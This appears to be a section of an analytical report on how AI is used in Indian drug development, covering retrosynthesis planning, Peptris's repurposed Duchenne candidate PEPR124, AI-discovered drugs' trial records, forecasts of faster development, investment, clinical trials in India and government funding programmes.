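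### Planning a cheaper way to make a molecule

AI could help Indian generic makers find different ways to make known ingredients. This is much closer to their existing work than drug discovery is, because the industry developed around process chemistry.

A planning program starts with the finished molecule and works backwards. It looks for a bond that a known reaction could have formed, splits the molecule there, and checks whether the pieces are for sale. If they aren't, the program splits them again. Some programs use reaction rules that chemists wrote by hand, and others learn from published experiments. Each split offers many choices, so the program scores unfinished routes, for example by the number of steps and the price of the materials, and continues with the best ones.

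The method has worked in the laboratory. In 2018 the chemist Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues used a program called Chematica to plan routes to eight molecules, seven of them biologically active and commercially valuable. Chemists then made all eight. Some of the routes gave better yields at lower cost than earlier methods, and others avoided patented routes.

Tim Cernak's group at the University of Michigan used the same software in 2021 to find new supply chains for 12 drugs that doctors were considering for COVID-19. The group excluded the usual starting materials so that the program would propose others. Chemists confirmed four new routes to the antiviral umifenovir and one to bromhexine, a cough medicine. An Indian company with a single Chinese supplier would want the same kind of help.

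These were small laboratory batches, and a route that is cheap at that scale can be expensive in a factory, where the cost also depends on recovering solvents, treating waste and controlling heat. Chinese plants have much of their advantage in these areas. No Indian company is known to have used an AI-planned route to cut the price of a commercial ingredient. The method also offers little for penicillin G and other fermentation products, because microbes do most of the chemistry, and improving production means changing the microbe or the conditions in the tank.

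A company that wants to depend less on China also has to set the program to exclude Chinese starting materials, much as Cernak's group excluded the usual ones. If it asks only for the cheapest route, the program will often choose a Chinese material, because that is the cheapest on sale. A route without Chinese materials may cost more, and a wholesaler who takes the lowest bid each day will not pay the difference.

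## India's own new drugs: what AI has sped up and what human trials still decide

A company that discovers a medicine can sell it for years without competing against wholesalers' daily bids. AI has made the first steps towards a new medicine affordable for small Indian companies, and several now have drug candidates. None is known to have brought an AI-discovered drug to market. AI seems to have contributed little or nothing to the Indian drugs that have earned large payments or American approval.

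### How Peptris found a drug for Duchenne

The best-documented Indian case is PEPR124, a candidate drug from the Bengaluru start-up Peptris for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a rare genetic disease that mainly affects boys. Patients cannot make working dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres, so their muscles waste away. Steroids slow the disease but stunt growth and weaken bones.

The body also makes utrophin, a similar protein that might do part of dystrophin's job. A drug that raised utrophin levels could help boys whatever their mutation, because it would not have to repair the faulty gene. Peptris's model, pepAI, predicted that a drug already approved for another purpose would raise them. The Week's *How Indian pharma uses AI to develop faster and cheaper medicines* (2024) describes such repurposing as the cheapest approach to drug discovery. The molecule already exists, and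 doctors know its main side effects.

*Peptris Technologies*, an entry in BiopharmaTrend's trade directory, says the company's software predicts how molecules and proteins interact, and can make 100 million predictions a day with near-laboratory accuracy. The accuracy is Peptris's own claim. The speed is more than repurposing needs, since pairing each of 3,000 approved drugs with each of 20,000 human proteins takes only 60 million predictions.

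Laboratory tests supported the prediction. *PEPR124 (RT001)*, a 2025 conference poster by Gullapalli, Viswanadha and colleagues, reports that the drug raised utrophin in mouse muscle cells and in human cells grown from a Duchenne patient. Mice with a version of the disease became stronger after 28 days of treatment. A 90-day study compared three doses of PEPR124 with deflazacort, a steroid that doctors prescribe for Duchenne. Both drugs improved the mice's performance on treadmill, grip and hanging tests. The combination did better than either drug alone on hanging time and on a blood marker of muscle damage. Unlike PEPR124, deflazacort held back the mice's weight gain.

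*RT001*, a second poster by Mukhopadhyay, Viswanadha and colleagues, adds results from 2026. Three-dimensional muscle grown from patients' stem cells tired less quickly when treated with the drug. In their summary, the researchers emphasise that the drug acts in several ways, including on cells involved in scarring and fat build-up in muscle, and do not mention utrophin. The drug may therefore work partly for reasons the model did not predict. That would not matter to a patient, but PEPR124 would then be weaker evidence that the model captures how the disease works.

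An earlier utrophin drug, ezutromid, also looked promising and then failed a 48-week Phase 2 trial. *PEPR112, A Repurposable AhR Antagonist Discovered Using AI/ML For Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (Gullapalli, Budni and colleagues) attributes the failure to the way the body absorbed and processed the drug. Peptris's second repurposed drug, PEPR112, acts on the same target as ezutromid and should avoid this problem. But if ezutromid failed because extra utrophin does not help patients enough, a better-absorbed drug would fail too, and mouse studies cannot rule that out.

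### The licence and the candidate's stage now

In March 2025 Peptris licensed PEPR124 to Revio Therapeutics, a start-up that develops new uses for approved medicines. Peptris kept the rights in the BRICS countries, which include India, China and Brazil, according to BioSpectrum's *Peptris Technologies out-licenses India’s first AI discovered drug candidate to Revio Therapeutics* (2025). The companies did not disclose the price. BioSpectrum calls Revio American, but all three Revio researchers on the 2025 poster list India as their location. The deal is therefore weaker evidence of foreign demand than a purchase by a large drug company would be.

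Sources disagree about how far the drug has progressed. BIO's *Peptris Technologies Pvt. Ltd* (2026), a listing for an American biotechnology convention in June, puts it in Phase 2. BCG's July report with HealthKois calls it ready for Phase 2, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expected human testing to begin during 2026. No public evidence shows that a Duchenne patient has taken it in a trial, so the listing probably refers to a planned Phase 2 trial. Revio can plan to start at Phase 2 because the drug has already been through safety testing for its original use. It also hopes to use an American approval route that lets a company rely on existing data about a known drug.

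Peptris raised ₹70 crore ($7.7 million) in February 2026. It plans to spend the money over 24 months on preparing its programmes for trials, starting new ones and hiring, according to BioSpectrum's *IAN Alpha Fund co-leads Rs 70 Cr Series A funding round* (2026). Peptris contracts out its laboratory work and earns its income from licences, milestone payments and royalties, according to Briter's company profile, *Peptris*. Its outsourcing is a small example of AI creating work for contract laboratories.

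The later steps cost far more. Vamorolone, another Duchenne drug, took about twelve years and $80 million to reach patients, including a decisive trial of 120 boys at 31 sites. The American government's medical research agency presents this as quick and cheap for a new type of drug (NIH, 2026). PEPR124 should need less because it is not a new molecule, but $80 million is ten times what Peptris raised.

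Repurposing also makes a drug harder to protect. Indian law does not allow patents on a new use of a known substance. If other companies already sell the ingredient in India, they could compete with Peptris in its home market, which would help families but hurt Peptris's investors. In the United States, a drug approved for a rare disease gets seven years of protection for that use, so Revio holds the more valuable rights.

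Peptris also designs molecules of its own, which would be easier to patent. It expects the first trial of one of these molecules to start in December 2027, eight years after the company was founded.

### Other Indian discovery companies

ImmunitoAI designs antibodies and tests them in its own laboratory. BCG reports that the company has cut antibody discovery from four or five years to less than one. It does not say how many of the antibodies worked or whether any is close to a trial, so the figure shows only that ImmunitoAI can finish the early steps quickly.

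At Centella Scientific in Hyderabad, AI-guided molecules for autoimmune diseases were active at concentrations below one micromolar, according to a customer story published by Microsoft. This is a respectable early result, but chemists usually want a drug candidate to be ten to a hundred times more potent, and they improve potency by making and testing many more variants.

An unsigned website, *AI Drug Discovery in India*, counts about 30 companies that use machine learning in drug discovery. It counts fewer than five AI-assisted molecules from Indian-led programmes in human trials, compared with at least 15 from China. The website is a weak source, but the low count of molecules in trials fits what the better-known companies report about themselves.

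### Indian drugs that found a buyer or won approval

Glenmark made the largest deal. In 2025 the American company AbbVie agreed to pay it $700 million upfront for ISB 2001, an antibody against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. AbbVie will pay up to about $1.2 billion more if the drug passes agreed stages. Most antibodies attach to one target, but ISB 2001 attaches to two on the cancer cell and one on an immune cell, bringing the cells together so that the immune cell can attack. AbbVie took the rights in North America, Europe, Japan and China, and Glenmark kept them in emerging markets.

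BCG does not credit AI with any part in the discovery. Ichnos Glenmark Innovation, the Glenmark company that developed the antibody, used an engineering method that predates today's AI models and did much of the research in Switzerland. It had been spending about $70 million a year, so the upfront payment equals about ten years of its budget. AbbVie could also judge the antibody by results from patients. The deal suggests that an Indian owner willing to pay for years of research and an early trial can sell a drug for a high price, but it provides little evidence about laboratories in India and none about AI.

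In 2026 the FDA approved Wockhardt's Zaynich for complicated urinary tract infections. The drug combines cefepime, an old antibiotic, with zidebactam, a new molecule that helps cefepime kill resistant bacteria. In the Phase 3 trial, which enrolled 530 patients, Wockhardt reported success in 89% of those who took Zaynich and 68% of those who took meropenem, a standard treatment for serious infections.

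AI probably played little part in finding zidebactam, because Wockhardt was already testing it in people around 2015. The years since then have gone to trials and regulatory review. Orchid Pharma's enmetazobactam, which BCG calls the first antibiotic invented in India to win FDA approval, took a similar path. Orchid licensed it to Allecra Therapeutics, a European company that ran the trials, and the FDA approved it in 2024, more than a decade after its invention.

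NexCAR19, a cancer treatment from the Mumbai company ImmunoACT, shows another way to succeed. Doctors take a patient's immune cells, and the company alters them to attack the cancer. American companies had already proved that the method works. ImmunoACT developed its own version and sells it for about $50,000, a tenth of the American price. India approved it in 2023, and about 500 patients have received it. Making a proven treatment cheaply is closer to what Indian companies already do well than finding a new drug target is, and the idea is less likely to fail.

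### How AI-discovered drugs have done in trials

Companies elsewhere have been testing AI-discovered drugs in people since about 2015, and their results help show how realistic India's hopes are. The table lists some of the best-known cases.

| Drug | What AI did | Disease | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP-1181 | Helped design the molecule | Obsessive-compulsive disorder | Dropped after Phase 1 (2022) |
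| BEN-2293 | Found the target and helped design the molecule | Eczema | No benefit in Phase 2 (2023) |
| REC-994 | Found a new use for a known compound | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Dropped after Phase 2 (2025) |
| Rentosertib | Found the target and designed the molecule | Lung scarring | Promising in a small Phase 2 trial (2024) |
| Zasocitinib | Helped design the molecule | Psoriasis | Succeeded in Phase 3 (2025) |
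| Baricitinib | Found a new use for an approved drug | COVID-19 | FDA approval for this use (2022) |

Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) made the most careful count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* By the end of 2023, 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed Phase 1 had succeeded (88%), compared with an average of 60% for all drugs in US government figures. In Phase 2, four of ten had succeeded (40%), compared with an average of 36%.

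The Phase 1 result suggests that AI helps companies choose molecules that people can tolerate. The Phase 2 result is much less informative because it covers only ten drugs. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the study does not show that AI has improved the odds at the stage where most drugs fail. Several people who wrote the study worked for BCG, which advises drug companies on AI.

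REC-994 is the closest parallel to PEPR124. The American company Recursion used AI to match this known compound to a rare disease. In Phase 2 the drug appeared safe, and early scans suggested that it was shrinking the malformations the disease causes. The effect did not last in longer follow-up, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Rentosertib is the strongest case that AI can discover drugs, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients in China, the 18 on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But the groups were small and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped, so a larger and longer trial is needed to confirm the benefit.

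Zasocitinib has gone further. The Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the drug had worked in two Phase 3 trials. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, since its designers relied heavily on physical simulations and chose a target that other companies already knew.

### The claim that AI cuts development to two to five years

The Down To Earth columnist Jishnu wrote in July that newer AI tools could cut drug development from the usual 10–15 years to an average of two to five. Jishnu gives no source for these figures and adds that industry veterans see AI as a more efficient way of working, not a shortcut. Das's *Pharma GCCs Tap AI to Fast-Track Drug Discovery* reports that Naveen Gullapalli, who heads Amgen's Indian business, expects AI to halve a process of 10–14 years. Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw, the founder of Biocon, said in November that AI could bring drugs from the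 laboratory to patients in one or two years instead of five to seven, according to Business Standard's *AI may cut drug development time, says Biocon's Kiran Mazumdar-Shaw* (2026).

If these forecasts refer to approved medicines, faster laboratory work alone cannot make any of them come true. On US government averages, trials and the regulator's review would still take more than seven years even if AI cut laboratory time to zero. The review alone averages 16 months, which is most of the two years at the upper end of Mazumdar-Shaw's forecast.

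Her forecast is more plausible if "patients" means the first people in a trial. Some estimates put the time to reach that point at six years or more, and Insilico has come close to her shorter figure. It took about 18 months to go from choosing rentosertib's target to a preclinical candidate, and reached human trials within another year. But Insilico had started in 2019, and results from the small Phase 2 trial did not come out until late 2024, five years later, with the largest trial still to be done.

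A molecule found quickly can still fail in human trials. Exscientia and Sumitomo found DSP-1181 in less than a year, when they would have expected to need more than four, but it did not meet their requirements in Phase 1.

Baricitinib did meet the two-to-five-year claim. In February 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used its software to suggest the arthritis drug as a treatment for COVID-19, and the FDA approved that use in May 2022. The drug was already on sale, hospitals were full of patients, and doctors knew within weeks who had recovered. Duchenne is rare and progresses slowly, so even if PEPR124 starts Phase 2 on time, it will probably need until 2030 or later to complete a decisive trial and the regulator's review.

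Faster development therefore depends on faster trials. Siddhartha Mukherjee, the physician who co-founded and runs the drug-discovery company Manas AI, called for faster trials with safeguards in New Delhi in November. He said India had a historic opportunity to make medicines faster, cheaper and better, according to Hindustan Times' *AI speeding up drug design; next step is faster, cheaper medicines* (2026).

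### Does AI lower the capital needed?

In October, the Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in *AI lowers the capital needed* (2026) that Indian scientists and companies are using AI to find promising drug candidates faster and at lower cost. Industry experts told CNA that the technology addresses only part of a long and risky process. In *Can AI help India move beyond manufacturing to drug innovation?* (2026), CNA also interviewed Mazumdar-Shaw about the opportunities and what India still needs.

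How much capital AI saves a company depends on when it plans to sell its drug. On the US averages, discovery and preclinical work cost $11.8 million per candidate and the three phases of trials cost $117 million. If AI halved the cost of discovery and preclinical work, a company like Peptris, which sells its candidates before the trials, would need half as much money. A company that takes a single candidate to the end of Phase 3 would save less than 5%.

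BCG estimates that trials cost 50–60% less in India than in the United States, which would bring the cost of all three phases down to roughly $47–59 million. At those prices, if Peptris spent everything it raised on trials, it could pay for one average Phase 1 trial and about half of a Phase 2 trial.

Cheap trials could become a bigger advantage as AI improves. Drug companies everywhere can use similar models, though Indian ones cannot always get the strongest. As design becomes cheaper for all of them, trials make up a larger share of the cost of developing a drug, so a country that runs good trials at half the price gains more. India does not yet run enough trials to benefit much.

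### Research spending and investors

BCG estimates that India spends $2–3 billion a year on drug research, compared with $70–75 billion in the United States, $55–60 billion in Europe and $15–20 billion in China. The gap in work done is smaller, because an Indian scientist costs 65–70% less than an American one. At American salaries, India's research would cost roughly $6–10 billion. But BCG bases its estimate mainly on what listed companies report, and Indian companies' research budgets include developing generics, so only part of the total goes to new drugs.

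China spends much less than Europe but has 15–20% of the world's new drugs in development. BCG attributes this to China's complete supply chain, lower wages and government investment. India also has lower wages, but it depends on China for many of its materials.

Private investors put $731 million into Indian pharmaceutical companies in the year to March 2026. BCG puts this at 2.1 times the total four years earlier, but the annual totals in between ranged from $109 million to $961 million, so the growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. At the US average of $515.8 million per approved drug, including failures, $731 million would pay for one drug and part of another. It would pay for more at India's lower costs, though some of the money went to companies that do not develop drugs.

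Few Indian investors know biotechnology. A founder told BCG that 10–15% of Indian venture capital firms have experience in it, compared with almost 60% in the United States. Investors without that experience may be unable to tell a good mouse study from a poor one, or may expect a return before the trials finish. Companies that need $10–50 million usually have to find it abroad, and foreign funds often want them to move their headquarters out of India first. Stock market rules also make it hard for biotechnology companies to sell shares to the public, so early investors have fewer ways to get their money back.

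Mazumdar-Shaw agrees that later funding is the problem. She said in October that start-ups' access to early capital had improved, but Business Today's *India is funding biotech startups, but investors aren't coming back* (2026) reports that investors are not returning for later rounds. AI could make this shortage worse by helping more start-ups reach the point of needing a trial, leaving more of them to compete for the same money.

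### Trials in India

India has about 15% of the world's disease burden but only about 4% of its clinical trials, according to BCG. These shares don't necessarily need to match, because companies also choose trial sites to suit regulators and customers in the markets where they hope to sell. Much of India's burden also comes from diseases that existing medicines can treat.

The shortage of early trials is more relevant to discovery. Foreign companies have mostly used India to recruit large numbers of patients for late trials. Many have hesitated to test a drug in people for the first time there because they are uneasy about how sites manage safety, according to Citeline (2024), a company that sells data on drug development. Citeline also reports that India has too few suitable sites. BCG adds that government hospitals lack trained investigators and trial managers. An Indian start-up may therefore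 have to run its first trial abroad and lose the cost advantage.

Permission to start a trial takes about 90 days in India and 30 in the United States. BCG reports that the Indian wait is falling to about 45 days, but novel treatments still take longer. The head of a contract research company recalled waiting six to eight months. The regulator relies on outside experts for unfamiliar treatments and has no separate process for gene or cell therapies.

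The government has begun to simplify the rules. It has cut the time allowed for approving a test licence, which a company needs to make or import a drug for testing, from 90 days to 45. For much non-commercial manufacturing, a company now only has to notify the regulator online. For low-risk drugs, it can also start studies comparing a generic with the original without waiting for permission, which mainly helps generic makers. BCG says one of the changes shortens "drug development timelines" from 180–270 days to 60–120, but this must refer to the paperwork before testing, because developing a drug takes years.

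Saving 45 days helps a start-up that has to pay salaries while it waits, but it is less than 2% of the seven or more years that trials and regulatory review take on average in the US. Recruiting patients faster could save more time, and India has many patients with common diseases, including about a quarter of the world's tuberculosis cases. It could therefore be a natural place to test treatments for neglected diseases, including any from Anthropic's own programmes.

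### What the government has funded

The largest new programme is Biopharma SHAKTI, which the government announced in its February 2026 budget with ₹10,000 crore (about $1.1 billion) to spend over five years. *Transforming India into a Global Biopharma Hub* (2026), from PIB, the government's press office, says the programme will pay for more than 1,000 accredited trial sites, specialist staff for the regulator, and three new pharmaceutical institutes. Its main purpose is to help companies develop and make biological medicines and biosimilars, but the trial sites and extra regulatory staff could also help those discovering new drugs, whether or not they use AI.

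The programme aims to win India 5% of the world market for biological medicines. The National Biopharma Mission, launched in 2017 with ₹1,500 crore and support from the World Bank, had a similar target of 5% of the global pharmaceutical market. That mission supported the first DNA-based COVID-19 vaccine, from Zydus. It also paid 85% of the trial costs for a copy of the diabetes drug liraglutide that sells for about a third of the imported price.

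Two other programmes fund research more directly. PRIP, which began in 2023 with ₹5,000 crore, supports new drugs as well as biosimilars and medical devices. Bio-RIDE has ₹9,197 crore for biotechnology in general, including farming and energy. Its budget covers the five years to March 2026, but the government launched it in September 2024, when more than half of that period had passed. It combined two existing schemes and added a new one for manufacturing, so much of the budget was not new money.

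BCG estimates that government funding for pharmaceutical and biotechnology innovation totals about $5 billion. About $3.8 billion is for infrastructure, including the industrial parks and production incentives meant to reduce imports of Chinese ingredients. The remaining $1.2 billion or so is closer to research and includes a $210 million fund that the government had announced but not yet committed.

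Much less has been spent. BCG says about $524 million of the infrastructure money, or 14%, has been spent. That number is doubtful because BCG gives the same figure for the total allocated to talent and research, and one may be a copying error. PIB published its figures the day after Biopharma SHAKTI was announced, so it could give only the budget.

Small companies also complain about the size of grants. BCG puts the maximum in India at about $52,000, compared with $2–3 million in the United States and Europe. The Indian figure seems to refer to the Biotechnology Ignition Grant, which offers start-ups up to ₹0.5 crore over 18 months. Some awards are larger, such as the ₹12.4 crore (about $1.4 million) received by a company that makes MRI scanners. An ignition grant could pay for a good deal of computing and a few laboratory tests, but it would cover less than 2% of an average Phase 1 trial,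 even at Indian prices.
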